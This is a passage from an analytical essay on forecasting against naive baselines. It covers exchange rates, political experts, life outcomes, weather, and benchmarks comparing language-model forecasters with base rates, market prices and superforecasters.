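Moosa and Burns (2015), in *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle*, argue that the random walk is unbeatable only when forecasts are judged by the size of their errors, as Meese and Rogoff judged them. A forecaster might be no use for predicting next month's exchange rate but still help an investor choose between currencies.

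*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026) offers the best recent evidence for this. Izadyar used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify about 175,000 economic data releases from 1996 to 2024, covering ten major currencies, by whether the news should strengthen the currency (positive), weaken it (negative) or do neither. Each prompt included the indicator's name, the published figure, the previous figure and the consensus forecast, but no date. Izadyar scored each currency by its share of positive releases minus its share of negative ones over the preceding months. At the end of every month, a simulated portfolio bought the two highest-scoring currencies and sold the two lowest-scoring.

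The portfolio's annual Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return, was above 0.7. That is respectable for such a simple strategy, and it is consistent with the record since 1983. An annual ratio of 0.7 is about 0.2 a month, so the average monthly gain is a fifth of the typical monthly swing. If returns are roughly normal, the portfolio makes money in 58% of months. Forecasting its average gain every month, instead of zero, would reduce squared error by only about 4%.

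An investor can profit from an edge of that size by repeating the bet for years, but it would barely help a traveller who wants to know the value of the euro in March. The portfolio also avoids much of what makes a single rate hard to predict. If the US dollar rises unexpectedly against every other currency, the gains and losses on the currencies bought and sold largely cancel out, whereas a forecast of the euro in dollars is off by the full amount. The portfolio's returns include interest too, so an investor who buys a high-interest currency and sells a low-interest one can profit even if the exchange rate doesn't move. When Izadyar tried to predict exchange rate changes alone, the scores still had some predictive power, but less.

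He also traded each currency separately against the dollar, which is closer to what a user asks about, and the results were weaker. Trading on the score for US news produced Sharpe ratios of about 0.4 to 0.5, while trading on the score for the other currency's own news produced results indistinguishable from zero.

The larger doubt is about the period. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so nearly all of the test covers years whose exchange rates the model may have read about. Izadyar ran four checks for this:

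- Asked to guess the year of each release, the model was right about 5.6% of the time on average, not far above the 3.4% expected from guessing among 29 years.
- GPT-3.5, whose training data ended two years earlier, gave similar labels before and after its own cutoff. Izadyar accepts that two years may be too short to reveal a small difference.
- The model couldn't reliably state the past correlations of inflation and unemployment with later currency returns.
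- A portfolio built from the model's direct recollections of which currencies rose had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, so it did remember some of the history. But the main strategy's returns moved slightly against that portfolio's, and its profits remained after allowing for it.

These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4o was recalling exchange rates, but they can't rule out a subtler kind of hindsight. The model was trained on decades of commentary and research about which economic news moves currencies. Much of that was written after the early years of the test, so an analyst in 1998 could not have read it. Izadyar's choices could also benefit from hindsight. He found that using only inflation, employment and broad activity data raised the Sharpe ratio by about 40%, but he identified those categories from the same returns.

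A backtest inside the training period can show that a pattern existed and that a consistent reading of the news would have captured it. Finding out whether anyone could have known to read the news that way, or whether the pattern will continue, requires new data. The twelve months of data after GPT-4o's cutoff are not enough, because with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.7, it takes about eight years for the average return to be two standard errors above zero.

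### Politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' political forecasts for almost twenty years. In the study, summarised in *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. They had difficulty outperforming even simple statistical models. Expert judgement might be expected to matter more on political questions, because most have no market price or long series of past values to look up.

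Most questions had three possible outcomes. One example Collins gives from *Expert Political Judgment* is whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above that. Experts divided ten points among the outcomes. Tetlock could then compare their forecasts with an even split, and with rules that gave each outcome its usual frequency or assumed that the recent trend would continue. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that experts were bad, other people were worse, and simple algorithms beat both. This is a more careful conclusion than the popular summary that experts did no better than chance.

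An expert can know a good deal and still score worse than an even split. Suppose an expert always gives 80% to one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the others. The original Brier score adds up the squared errors on all three outcomes, and lower is better. The expert scores 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong, while an even split always scores 0.67, so the expert has to be right about 57% of the time to do better. An expert who is right half the time beats the 33% expected from chance, but their average score of 0.76 is worse than the even split's.

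Tetlock found that overconfidence was worst among experts who scored high on "need for closure", a dislike of leaving questions open, particularly when they made longer-range forecasts in their own speciality. He called these experts "hedgehogs", and they did worse than the more open-minded "foxes". But the study measured how experts usually forecast, which may not be the best they can do. They had no prize to win, and Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part.

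In 2011, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament between five teams. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions mostly concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The project also put its top 2% of forecasters into teams of "superforecasters", who did just as well the following year, which luck alone would not explain.

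These results show that some people forecast politics better than others, and that practice and good methods help. They don't show how much better the winners did than a naive baseline, because the control group was untrained people forecasting alone. The winning method was on the right side of 50% in 86% of its daily forecasts, but always predicting no change might also do well on such questions, and some of those forecasts were made shortly before the answer was known. The comparison with experts is also uncertain. Hickman notes in *How Not To Predict The Future* that Tetlock's first study did not compare experts with superforecasters, and that researchers dispute whether later wins over intelligence analysts came from better forecasters or from a better way of combining their answers.

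Much of the winners' method was to use baselines well. The project trained people to look for a reference class, extrapolate trends and average the available polls and models. About an hour of this training is enough to teach the habit, and trained forecasters were roughly 10% more accurate than untrained ones.

Hickman, a forecaster, gives an example of what happens without that anchor. In September 2022 she had to estimate the probability that Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed the ways he might leave, including death, retirement and a coup, gave each a small probability and added them up. This left him a 72% chance of staying, while the crowd on the same platform gave him 94%, and he did stay. Forecasters can easily think of more ways for something to change, and each one pushes the forecast away from "no change",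 whether or not the shift is justified. A language model can produce such a list in seconds, so an AI advisor should be especially wary of this mistake.

Expertise can make the problem worse. Hickman describes a former US diplomat who had worked on China for years and qualified as a superforecaster, but did badly on questions about China and better on questions about Africa, where he had no experience. This is one anecdote, but it agrees with what Tetlock found about experts forecasting in their own fields.

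### Life outcomes

Experts and currency models may have failed because they had too little data about each case. The Fragile Families Challenge tested forecasters who had plenty. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues, describes how 160 teams received data from a long-running study of several thousand American families. The data included thousands of variables per family, collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted, a parent had lost a job, or a parent had taken job training. The organisers scored the predictions against outcomes they had withheld for some of the families.

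They also built a benchmark with four variables. Three described the mother at the birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. This benchmark uses a little information about the case, so it is slightly more than a naive baseline, but anyone could build it in a few minutes.

The best of the 160 entries were only slightly better than the benchmark. Salganik and colleagues measured accuracy as the fraction by which a model reduced the squared error of predicting the average for everyone. For yes/no outcomes, this is the Brier skill score. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives training-data base rates of 21% for job loss, 23% for job training and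 6% for eviction. Always predicting a 21% chance of job loss gives a Brier score of about 0.166, and a skill score of 0.05 lowers it to 0.158.

The errors depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the technique, so the teams tended to be wrong about the same families. If every team misses the same cases, a more sophisticated algorithm or an average of all the entries won't help much. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families at length to find out what the data had missed. They conclude that people who use such predictions to make important decisions should expect life outcomes to be hard to predict.

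The Challenge shows that having a detailed file on someone is weak evidence that a forecaster can beat the baseline. It doesn't prove that these outcomes are unpredictable in principle, because a few thousand families is a small sample for thousands of variables and six years is a long gap. A user who tells an assistant their whole history and asks whether they will lose their job is supplying the kind of detail that added very little in the Challenge. The assistant should start with how often people in that occupation lose their jobs, and adjust that rate for something specific and recent, such as an announced closure.

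### Weather

Weather forecasters routinely score their forecasts against persistence (the same weather as today) and climatology (normal weather for the date). Forecasts for tomorrow are much more accurate than either. The advantage over climatology shrinks with each further day because small errors in measuring the current state of the atmosphere grow over time. For the weather on a particular day, most of that advantage is gone after about two weeks.

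As this happens, the forecaster should apply the weighting rule. Suppose predicted departures from normal temperature vary as much as actual ones, and let *r* be the correlation between the two. The raw forecast's expected squared error is 2(1 − *r*) times climatology's. Multiplying each predicted departure by *r* reduces the error to 1 − *r*² times climatology's.

| Correlation with the outcome | Error of the raw forecast | Error after adjustment | Error of climatology |
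| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

Adjusting a weather forecast towards climatology, the average for the time of year, makes little difference at short range. Once the correlation between forecast and outcome falls below 0.5, the unadjusted forecast is worse than climatology. At very long range, a single computer simulation produces weather that is realistic for the season but unrelated to the actual day's weather, and its expected squared error is twice that of climatology. Forecasting centres therefore average many slightly different simulations, which pulls the forecast towards climatology as the simulations diverge.

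The same formula covers persistence, with *r* as the correlation between today's weather and the later day's. That correlation fades within days, so persistence is a decent baseline for tomorrow but a poor one for next week. For exchange rates, "no change" remains the usual baseline even months ahead. Markets, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts. Traders who can predict that the euro will rise buy it now, which pushes the price up and removes the opportunity.

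Since 2023, AI models that learn from decades of weather records, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and GenCast, have outperformed leading physics-based systems on most of the measures their developers tested, at ranges of up to 10 or 15 days. They have somewhat extended how far ahead forecasts are useful, but accuracy still declines at longer ranges.

Specialised models have this edge, but a general assistant doesn't share it just because it is also AI. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that weather has strong specialist baselines, and they find no established evidence that language models extrapolate numbers better than specialised forecasting models. Someone who asks an assistant about tomorrow's rain should get the latest published forecast. If they are planning a wedding for next June, the assistant should tell them how often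 it rains in that area in June and suggest that they check the forecast the week before.

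## Language models scored against base rates and market prices

The best AI systems now forecast politics, economics and other news about as well as the best human forecasters, a far better record than the experts in Tetlock's first study had. But a system can match the best people and still be less accurate than the market price, so comparing it with people isn't enough to decide whether an assistant should give its own view.

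The main evidence that AI systems have reached parity with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares the two. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into sub-questions, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. Tests for a difference in accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, Cassi was the first model to rank above the superforecasters.

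The institute says this is better evidence of parity than of AI being ahead. The superforecasters last took part in July 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable.

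The forecasting site Metaculus avoids relying on an old human record by recruiting ten professional forecasters for each season of its contest, FutureEval. It hides their forecasts so the bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, that is like giving the eventual outcome 70.2% instead of 70%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, or roughly 70% against 57%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a combined forecast from all 274 bots was 12 points behind.

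Most of the top systems put a language model through a long research routine, and someone who opens ChatGPT or Claude doesn't get all of it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised ones. A bot that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a news search came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. It also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

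de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains the improvement partly by how well AI uses baselines. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks their main advantage is that they can support almost every part of a forecast with historical base rates, where a person short of time has to rely on judgement.

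### Against the base rate

A language model that can't search has a much smaller advantage over the base rate. Li and colleagues tested four Claude models without search (Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 4.1 and 4.6) on 1,152 to 1,502 later questions each, and the models beat the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033 on the Brier score. Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the base rate, and the 32-billion-parameter version beat the base rate by only 0.006, a difference that chance could explain.

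The newer versions in the test did not do better than the older ones. Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant improvement on Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 was significantly worse than Opus 4.1, by 0.009. FutureEval's bots improved a great deal over roughly the same period, so better search and research routines may explain much of their progress. All the models tested now have successors, which may do better.

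The later questions resolved on or after 30 June 2025. For three of the four Claude models, training data ran past that date (to July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6), so it may have included some of the outcomes. This probably doesn't explain their lead over the base rate, because Opus 4.1, whose data stopped in March 2025, had the best score.

The scores also varied by subject, with Opus 4.1 scoring 0.123 on weather questions and 0.205 on sports. Any sensible forecaster gets a lower Brier score when outcomes are lopsided, so this gap doesn't show that an advisor has more of an edge on the weather. To judge that, the advisor would have to compare its score on each subject with the score from always forecasting that subject's base rate.

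Language models did worse in an earlier test. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which uses questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. According to Li and colleagues' summary, leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions, and most scored worse than the base rate. That baseline was easy to beat, because always forecasting a base rate of about 42% scores 0.244, hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A model with any relevant information about the events should beat that unless overconfidence worsens its score more than the information improves it.

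### Against the market price

Market prices are much harder to beat. Half of the 500 questions in each ForecastBench round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Each of these questions includes the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a forecaster can do well by repeating that number. Dominus (2026) calculated how well this strategy does in *The Copier Line*, using 423,396 forecasts on market questions that had resolved by August 2026.

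ForecastBench adjusts for differences in question difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so the market price on the due date scores zero. It then converts the result to an index, 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the forecaster's adjusted Brier score. Higher is better on this index, and always answering 50% scores about 50.

| Forecast on market questions | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
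| --- | --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price in the question | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's best entry | 76.6 | 0.055 |

ForecastBench runs its baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. The models scored barely better than a constant 50% forecast when they weren't given the price. Seeing it improved their scores by about 16 index points, but their changes to the price raised the error by about a fifth, so they would have scored better by copying it.

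Dominus also tested each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. Without the correction, two were significantly more accurate. Cassi's entry had a Brier score 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' median was 0.017 better. About 90 entries had results consistent with no advantage over the market, and even if none of them had one, about two would be expected by chance to come out significantly ahead in uncorrected tests.

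Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. On that test, their p-values are 0.004 and 0.017, respectively. The argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison from the start, although they had only 57 resolved questions. The institute singled out Cassi because it had already done well on much of the same data, so its success in the test is partly a result of that selection.

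*The Copier Line* tests the 442 against the price on the due date, although it describes them as worse than the price they had received. The due-date price is ten days newer and more accurate, so some of the 442 may have done no worse than the older price. By a simple count without a significance test, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no higher than a forecaster who copied the older price. The newer price is still the more useful comparison for an advisor, because a user who wants a forecast today can look up today's price.

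The score for copying market prices depends on the questions. Submitting the market price on the due date scored 76.31 in April and 72.26 in August, as the average question became harder. The superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over roughly the same months, even though their forecasts hadn't changed. About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, which left little room to improve on the price.

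It is also hard to tell which systems copy the market price. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. Dominus notes that it might have used the supplied price or looked up a newer one. The outside teams don't publish their prompts. The superforecasters had the price too, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right".

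Good Judgment treats copying the market as a weakness and cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions. An AI system matched the market in that test and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 decision, holding their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The gain was small, since a forecast of 92% has a squared error of only 0.0064 when the event happens. For someone who just wants a probability, the market price is a good answer, as long as the assistant says where the number came from.

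At least one system may do better than the market price. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a system called BLF on 200 ForecastBench market questions from autumn 2025. BLF revises a written summary of the evidence after each search and averages the forecasts from five separate attempts. It scored 85.2 on the index, significantly higher than the 81.5 for the price alone. No other system in the test, including an earlier Cassi entry, differed significantly from the price.

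The test used past questions, and searching for information on such questions can reveal their outcomes despite date filters, as Tao and colleagues found. Murphy used several filters to prevent this, and a later audit put the remaining leakage rate at about 1.5%. The age of the price could be a bigger problem. If Murphy used the prices that come with ForecastBench questions, BLF could read ten days of news published after traders set those prices. It would then have beaten an old market price, which is easier than beating a current one.

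Profits would be more direct evidence of an edge. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of a forecasting start-up says that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. However, the founder has a product to sell, and people whose bots lost money have less reason to report their results.

### When disagreement with the price is informative

A model that is less accurate than the market overall may still be more accurate on some questions. *TimeSeek* looked for such questions by testing ten models at five points in the life of each of 150 Kalshi markets. The models could search the web but not see the price. All ten did worse than the market overall, but how much worse depended on how certain the market was. In the table, a positive skill score means the model beat the price.

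| Market price | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Range for all ten models | When Claude differed by over 20 points, outcome on its side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% to 60% | +0.301 | +0.217 | −0.123 to +0.301 | 80.9% of 68 cases |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | +0.074 | −0.001 | −0.413 to +0.077 | 65.4% of 52 cases |
| 10% to 30%, or 70% to 90% | −0.188 | −0.433 | −0.857 to −0.188 | – |
| Below 10% or above 90% | −0.692 | −1.069 | −1.680 to −0.692 | 19.8% of 81 cases |

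Part of this pattern comes from the arithmetic of the skill score. Suppose the price is exactly right and a model's forecast is 20 points away from it. The model's expected Brier score is then 0.2² = 0.04 higher than the market's, whatever the price. At a price of 50%, the market's expected score is 0.25, so the model's skill score is −0.16. At 95%, the market's expected score is 0.0475, so the same error gives a skill score of −0.84.

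But arithmetic can't explain the positive scores on the most uncertain markets. When Claude disagreed by a large margin with a price between 40% and 60%, it was right about four times in five, while such a price implies at most three in five. An advisor with that record should give its own view.

In near-certain markets, where the price was above 90% or below 10%, Claude's large disagreements with the price were in the right direction only 19.8% of the time. Even that is surprisingly often, since such prices imply a rate below 10%. Claude's disagreement was apparently a sign that the price was less reliable than usual. Based on the 19.8% rate and the skill score for these cases (−0.720), the best weight on Claude's view is roughly a quarter. Replacing a price of 95% with Claude's typical answer of about 40% was a bad mistake, but lowering it to about 80% might have helped.

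These figures have no confidence intervals. Each market also appears up to five times, so the 16 surprises among the 81 cases could come from just a few markets.

Claude's skill score also fell from +0.167 just after a market opened to −0.829 just before it closed. Half of the markets had less than about $35,000 of trading in total, and an early price near 50% may mean only that few people have traded. In that case, beating the price is little harder than beating a constant 50%. *When Do Language Models Add Value* (2026) supports this explanation with results from four open-weight models on 4,974 questions. The model's correction to the market or crowd forecast shrank as more people took part.

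So an advisor should check how much trading lies behind a price before departing from it, rather than rely on its own confidence. *When Do Language Models Add Value* also found that a model's past accuracy relative to the other forecast was a better guide to when to use the model than its stated confidence.

Performance against the market also varied by subject. In *TimeSeek*, all ten models did worse than the market on politics and financial markets, which people often ask about, while Claude beat it on sports and economic statistics. Searching didn't always help. On politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without searching (−0.005) but fell far behind when it searched (−0.484).

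### Adjusting a supplied forecast

ForecastBench's baseline models made the supplied price worse, but a different instruction might have limited the damage. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested this on 856 Kalshi markets about whether a company would mention a particular word in its next earnings call. They gave GPT-5.1 different amounts of information a week before each call:

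| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 with no news, transcript or price | 0.2635 |
| With recent news and the previous call's transcript | 0.1991 |
| With the price added as one more piece of information | 0.1674 |
| With an instruction to start from the price and update it | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% updated forecast | 0.1392 |

Instructing GPT-5.1 to start from the market price removed about three-quarters of its disadvantage against the market, though it was still slightly less accurate than the price. Without the instruction, the model was also given the price but used it less well, perhaps because it formed its own estimate and treated the price as one piece of evidence among many.

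Only the mixture beat the market, by 0.001. That gain is about one standard error, by a rough calculation from the scores, so it could easily be due to chance. The updated forecasts did best where the market was unsure. Among cases where the model and the market fell on opposite sides of 50%, the model was closer to the outcome in 22 of 38 when the price was between 50% and 70%, but in only 1 of 14 when the price was above 70%.

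Murphy's system, BLF, gained much more from the market price. Before a final calibration step, it scored 77.1 on market questions without the price and 84.2 with it. Removing web search instead of the price lowered the score by 8.4 points, so the price, which takes a second to look up, helped almost as much as web search.

Language models can also correct statistical forecasts. Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, gave twelve models 71 forecasting tasks, each with a series of past numbers and a text containing information missing from the numbers. The models either made a forecast from scratch or corrected one from a statistical model. Correction gave the best result for eight of the twelve. It halved the error of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, from 0.687 to 0.344, below the 0.382 of the statistical forecast it started from.

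The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, did better when it forecast from scratch, with an error of 0.173 against 0.194 for its best corrected forecast. Some of the smallest models made the statistical forecast worse. Starting from a supplied forecast therefore seems to help models that are poor at working with numbers but can understand the text.

These tasks favour adjusting the baseline, because each text contains something that changes the forecast. A user who asks where the euro will be in March usually supplies no such fact, and a model told to adjust a forecast of "no change" may invent a reason to do so. Even on these tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's forecast improved substantially in only 79% of the cases Ashok and colleagues checked, although the model correctly explained in all of them how the text should affect the forecast.

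Metaculus requires its own bots, before answering a yes/no question, to state what would happen if nothing changed. The prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", but the bot decides how much weight to give this baseline.

### Trusting a pattern too much

A model can also rely too heavily on past patterns. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 to forecast whether the Council of the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The Council had amended them in February, April, July and September. The agent put the probability at 95% in each of two runs, but the next amendment came in March 2026.

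The agent had found the facts that should have lowered its forecast. The September amendment was a comprehensive overhaul timed for a mid-October deadline, and after that the Council had little reason to act again before the new year. The agent wrote in its notes that the amendment might reduce the need for further action, but it dismissed the point because a pause of several months would contradict "established patterns".

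The base rate didn't justify 95%, although the forecast looks like too much deference to it. Four amendments in the nine and a half months to mid-October is about one every ten weeks, and the question covered eleven weeks. If amendments came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one would be about two-thirds. The agent could reach 95% only by assuming that the Council kept to a regular schedule. A forecast based only on the rate would still have been on the wrong side of 50%, but its squared error would have been about 0.43 instead of 0.90.

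In another of FutureSearch's cases, the agent gave an 85% chance that Argentina's peso would lose at least 8% against the dollar between mid-October and the end of 2025. The peso had already lost 6.5% in five days, and the agent expected the fall to continue. The peso then rallied after an election, and the loss at the end of the year was about 5%. A persistence forecast would have put the loss at 6.5%, below the threshold. The agent's mistake was to extend a price trend when "no change" was the better baseline.

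The agent also gave only a 25% chance that turnout in New York's 2025 mayoral election would reach 1.3 million, because turnout hadn't been that high since 2001. About 2.2 million people voted. Past turnout was a bad guide this time, and the agent had more recent evidence, because turnout in the 2025 primary had already matched that of recent general elections.

FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, found these cases by reviewing its agents' failures. The author has seen this mistake more often than the reverse, but a collection of failures can't show how often the agents were right to trust a pattern. The pattern probably continued most of the time.

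Forecasts of AI itself have had the same problem. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year, and by November it had solved one. These problems are a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and decades of slow progress by human mathematicians were a poor reference class once AI could do the work.

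## Experiments that ask models to predict the unpredictable

In most tests of AI forecasting, a well-informed model can improve on the base rate. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) instead used questions on which almost nothing helps, such as whether a share will be worth more in ten trading days than it is today. The naive baseline for such a question is 50%. Twelve language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, rarely gave a forecast when they saw only the question, but did so more than half the time when it came with a professional-looking panel of market data.

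### The questions and the three choices

Each prompt told the model that it was helping a client and offered it three choices:

- answer, by giving its best "directional probabilistic call"
- search the web, which could not return information about events that had not happened yet
- decline, by telling the client that no tool or analysis could reliably settle the question

The main set had 40 cases, half of which ended in a rise, so always answering "higher" would be right half the time. All the dates fell after the models' training data ended, so no model could remember the outcome. An even split doesn't show that nobody could tell the rises from the falls, so for that Aggarwal relies on the theory that market prices already reflect what traders know. The poor record of short-term price forecasts supports this theory.

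Aggarwal varied how much data came with each question. The full panel contained technical indicators, which traders calculate from past prices and trading volumes. Aggarwal then used smaller panels to repeat the test with cryptocurrency prices 30 days ahead, sports fixtures, and rain ten days ahead. The table shows how often the models chose to answer.

| Data shown | Shares | Crypto | Sports | Weather |
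| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 6.5% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| Current and earlier values | 14.8% | 22.6% | 29.2% | 5.6% |
| Panel | 54.0% | 34.7% | 36.8% | 55.7% |
| Panel for a different asset | 3.5% | – | – | – |

A model that declined everything would look perfect on these questions, so in the three repeat tests Aggarwal added questions that could be answered from the panel, such as whether a momentum indicator was above 42.6. The models declined none of these 864 questions and made one error in 859 answers. So they could read the panels, and they were willing to answer when the panels contained the answer.

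### Invented data

Aggarwal next tested whether the data had to be true. In one version of the panel, every number came from a different date in the same asset's history, adjusted to be consistent with the others. The models answered 36.8% of questions when given this invented panel and 37.6% when given the real one.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the invented figures looked like any other panel for that asset and the models had no current data to check them against. Even a careful forecaster would respond to both kinds of panel in the same way on average. The result does show that extra indicators made the models more willing to answer, whatever the indicators contained.

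The comparison figure, 24.5% of questions answered, comes from a condition that Aggarwal calls "no panel" but describes as including the price, its seven-day change and two indicators. The experiment therefore compared a small panel with a larger one. In a separate test of seven models on crypto questions, the share of questions answered rose from 0% with no indicators to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

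### Differences between models

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the crypto, sports and weather tests, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version answered every unpredictable question that came with a panel. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 86% of them, Grok 4.3 answered 11%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered none. In the experiment with invented panels, four models never answered and three nearly always did. Most of the increase came from three Claude models, which answered 1.4% of the time with the small panel and 40.3% with the larger one, real or invented.

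The same model could also behave very differently between experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 never answered with the small panel in the invented-data experiment. In the repeat tests, it answered 86% of the questions, which works out to 62 of 72, so it must have answered at least 14 of the 24 about crypto, which used a panel of the same design. Aggarwal attributes such differences to the choice of cases. If so, a model's score on one set of questions does little to predict whether it will decline on another.

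### Asking first whether anyone could know

In another version of the share-price test, Aggarwal told the models to decide whether each question was knowable before choosing what to do. They called the question irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time when the full panel was present, and answered fewer than 1% of the questions they described that way. The instruction lowered the answer rate from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to "be thorough and diligent" lowered it only to 47.6%.

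Aggarwal takes this as evidence that the models can already make the right judgement but don't apply it. The instruction may also have suggested the answer. In pilot runs, either a reminder that 50 means a coin flip or an explicit "unknowable" option was enough to suppress the effect. Either way, developers can easily add standing instructions for an assistant to check whether the outcome is predictable and to treat the baseline as an acceptable answer.

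### When "50%" counts as a failure

Aggarwal counts any answer to an unpredictable question as a failure, including "50%". But an advisor that gives this baseline and explains why is deferring. None of the three choices fits that response well, because the model can state a probability only by choosing to answer. Yet Aggarwal describes "50%" as neither right nor wrong when a model gives it in response to an answerable question.

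The instructions for *AlphaBet* (2026), a forecasting agent, tell the model to commit to an answer, to express its uncertainty in the probabilities instead of answering "uncertain", and to move from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would answer 50% to every one of Aggarwal's share-price questions and fail them all.

The headline result depends heavily on the rule. If only answers at least 15 points from 50% count, the rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. For the bare question, the stricter rate was at most 6.5%, because the models answered only 6.5% of those questions. The panel therefore raised the stricter rate by between 1 and 7.5 percentage points, rather than 48. The 257 probabilities that the models gave with the full panel were on average only 7.7 points from 50%, and Aggarwal's breakdown implies that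 at least 40 were within five points of it.

The first of the two findings that survive is that the panel often led the model to give the client a forecast, although the outcome was no more predictable. Without the panel, the model usually said that nobody could know or proposed searching first. A user can trigger the same change by pasting in a chart.

The forecasts also did worse than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250. If the price movements were coin flips, leaning 7.7 points away from 50% should raise the score by only about 0.006. The actual increase was about five times that because the models leaned the wrong way. When they put the chance of a rise at 55% to 65%, the price rose 35% of the time, and when they put it at 35% to 45%, it rose 67% of the time. They tended to predict that recent movements would continue, and in this period the movements apparently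 reversed.

The scores support giving these views no weight. They don't justify doing the opposite, which would help a client only if the models were reliably wrong, and 40 cases are far too few to establish that. Testing twelve models added little independent evidence because they agreed with one another 90% of the time.

The weather questions are harder to interpret. Their panel included a rain probability from an ensemble of simulations, and such forecasts have modest skill at ten days. If the panel gave a 24% chance of rain and a model answered 24%, it was repeating a published forecast that may well have been more accurate than the local base rate. Aggarwal scores this as a failure, but acknowledges the problem and calls weather the weakest of the four tests.

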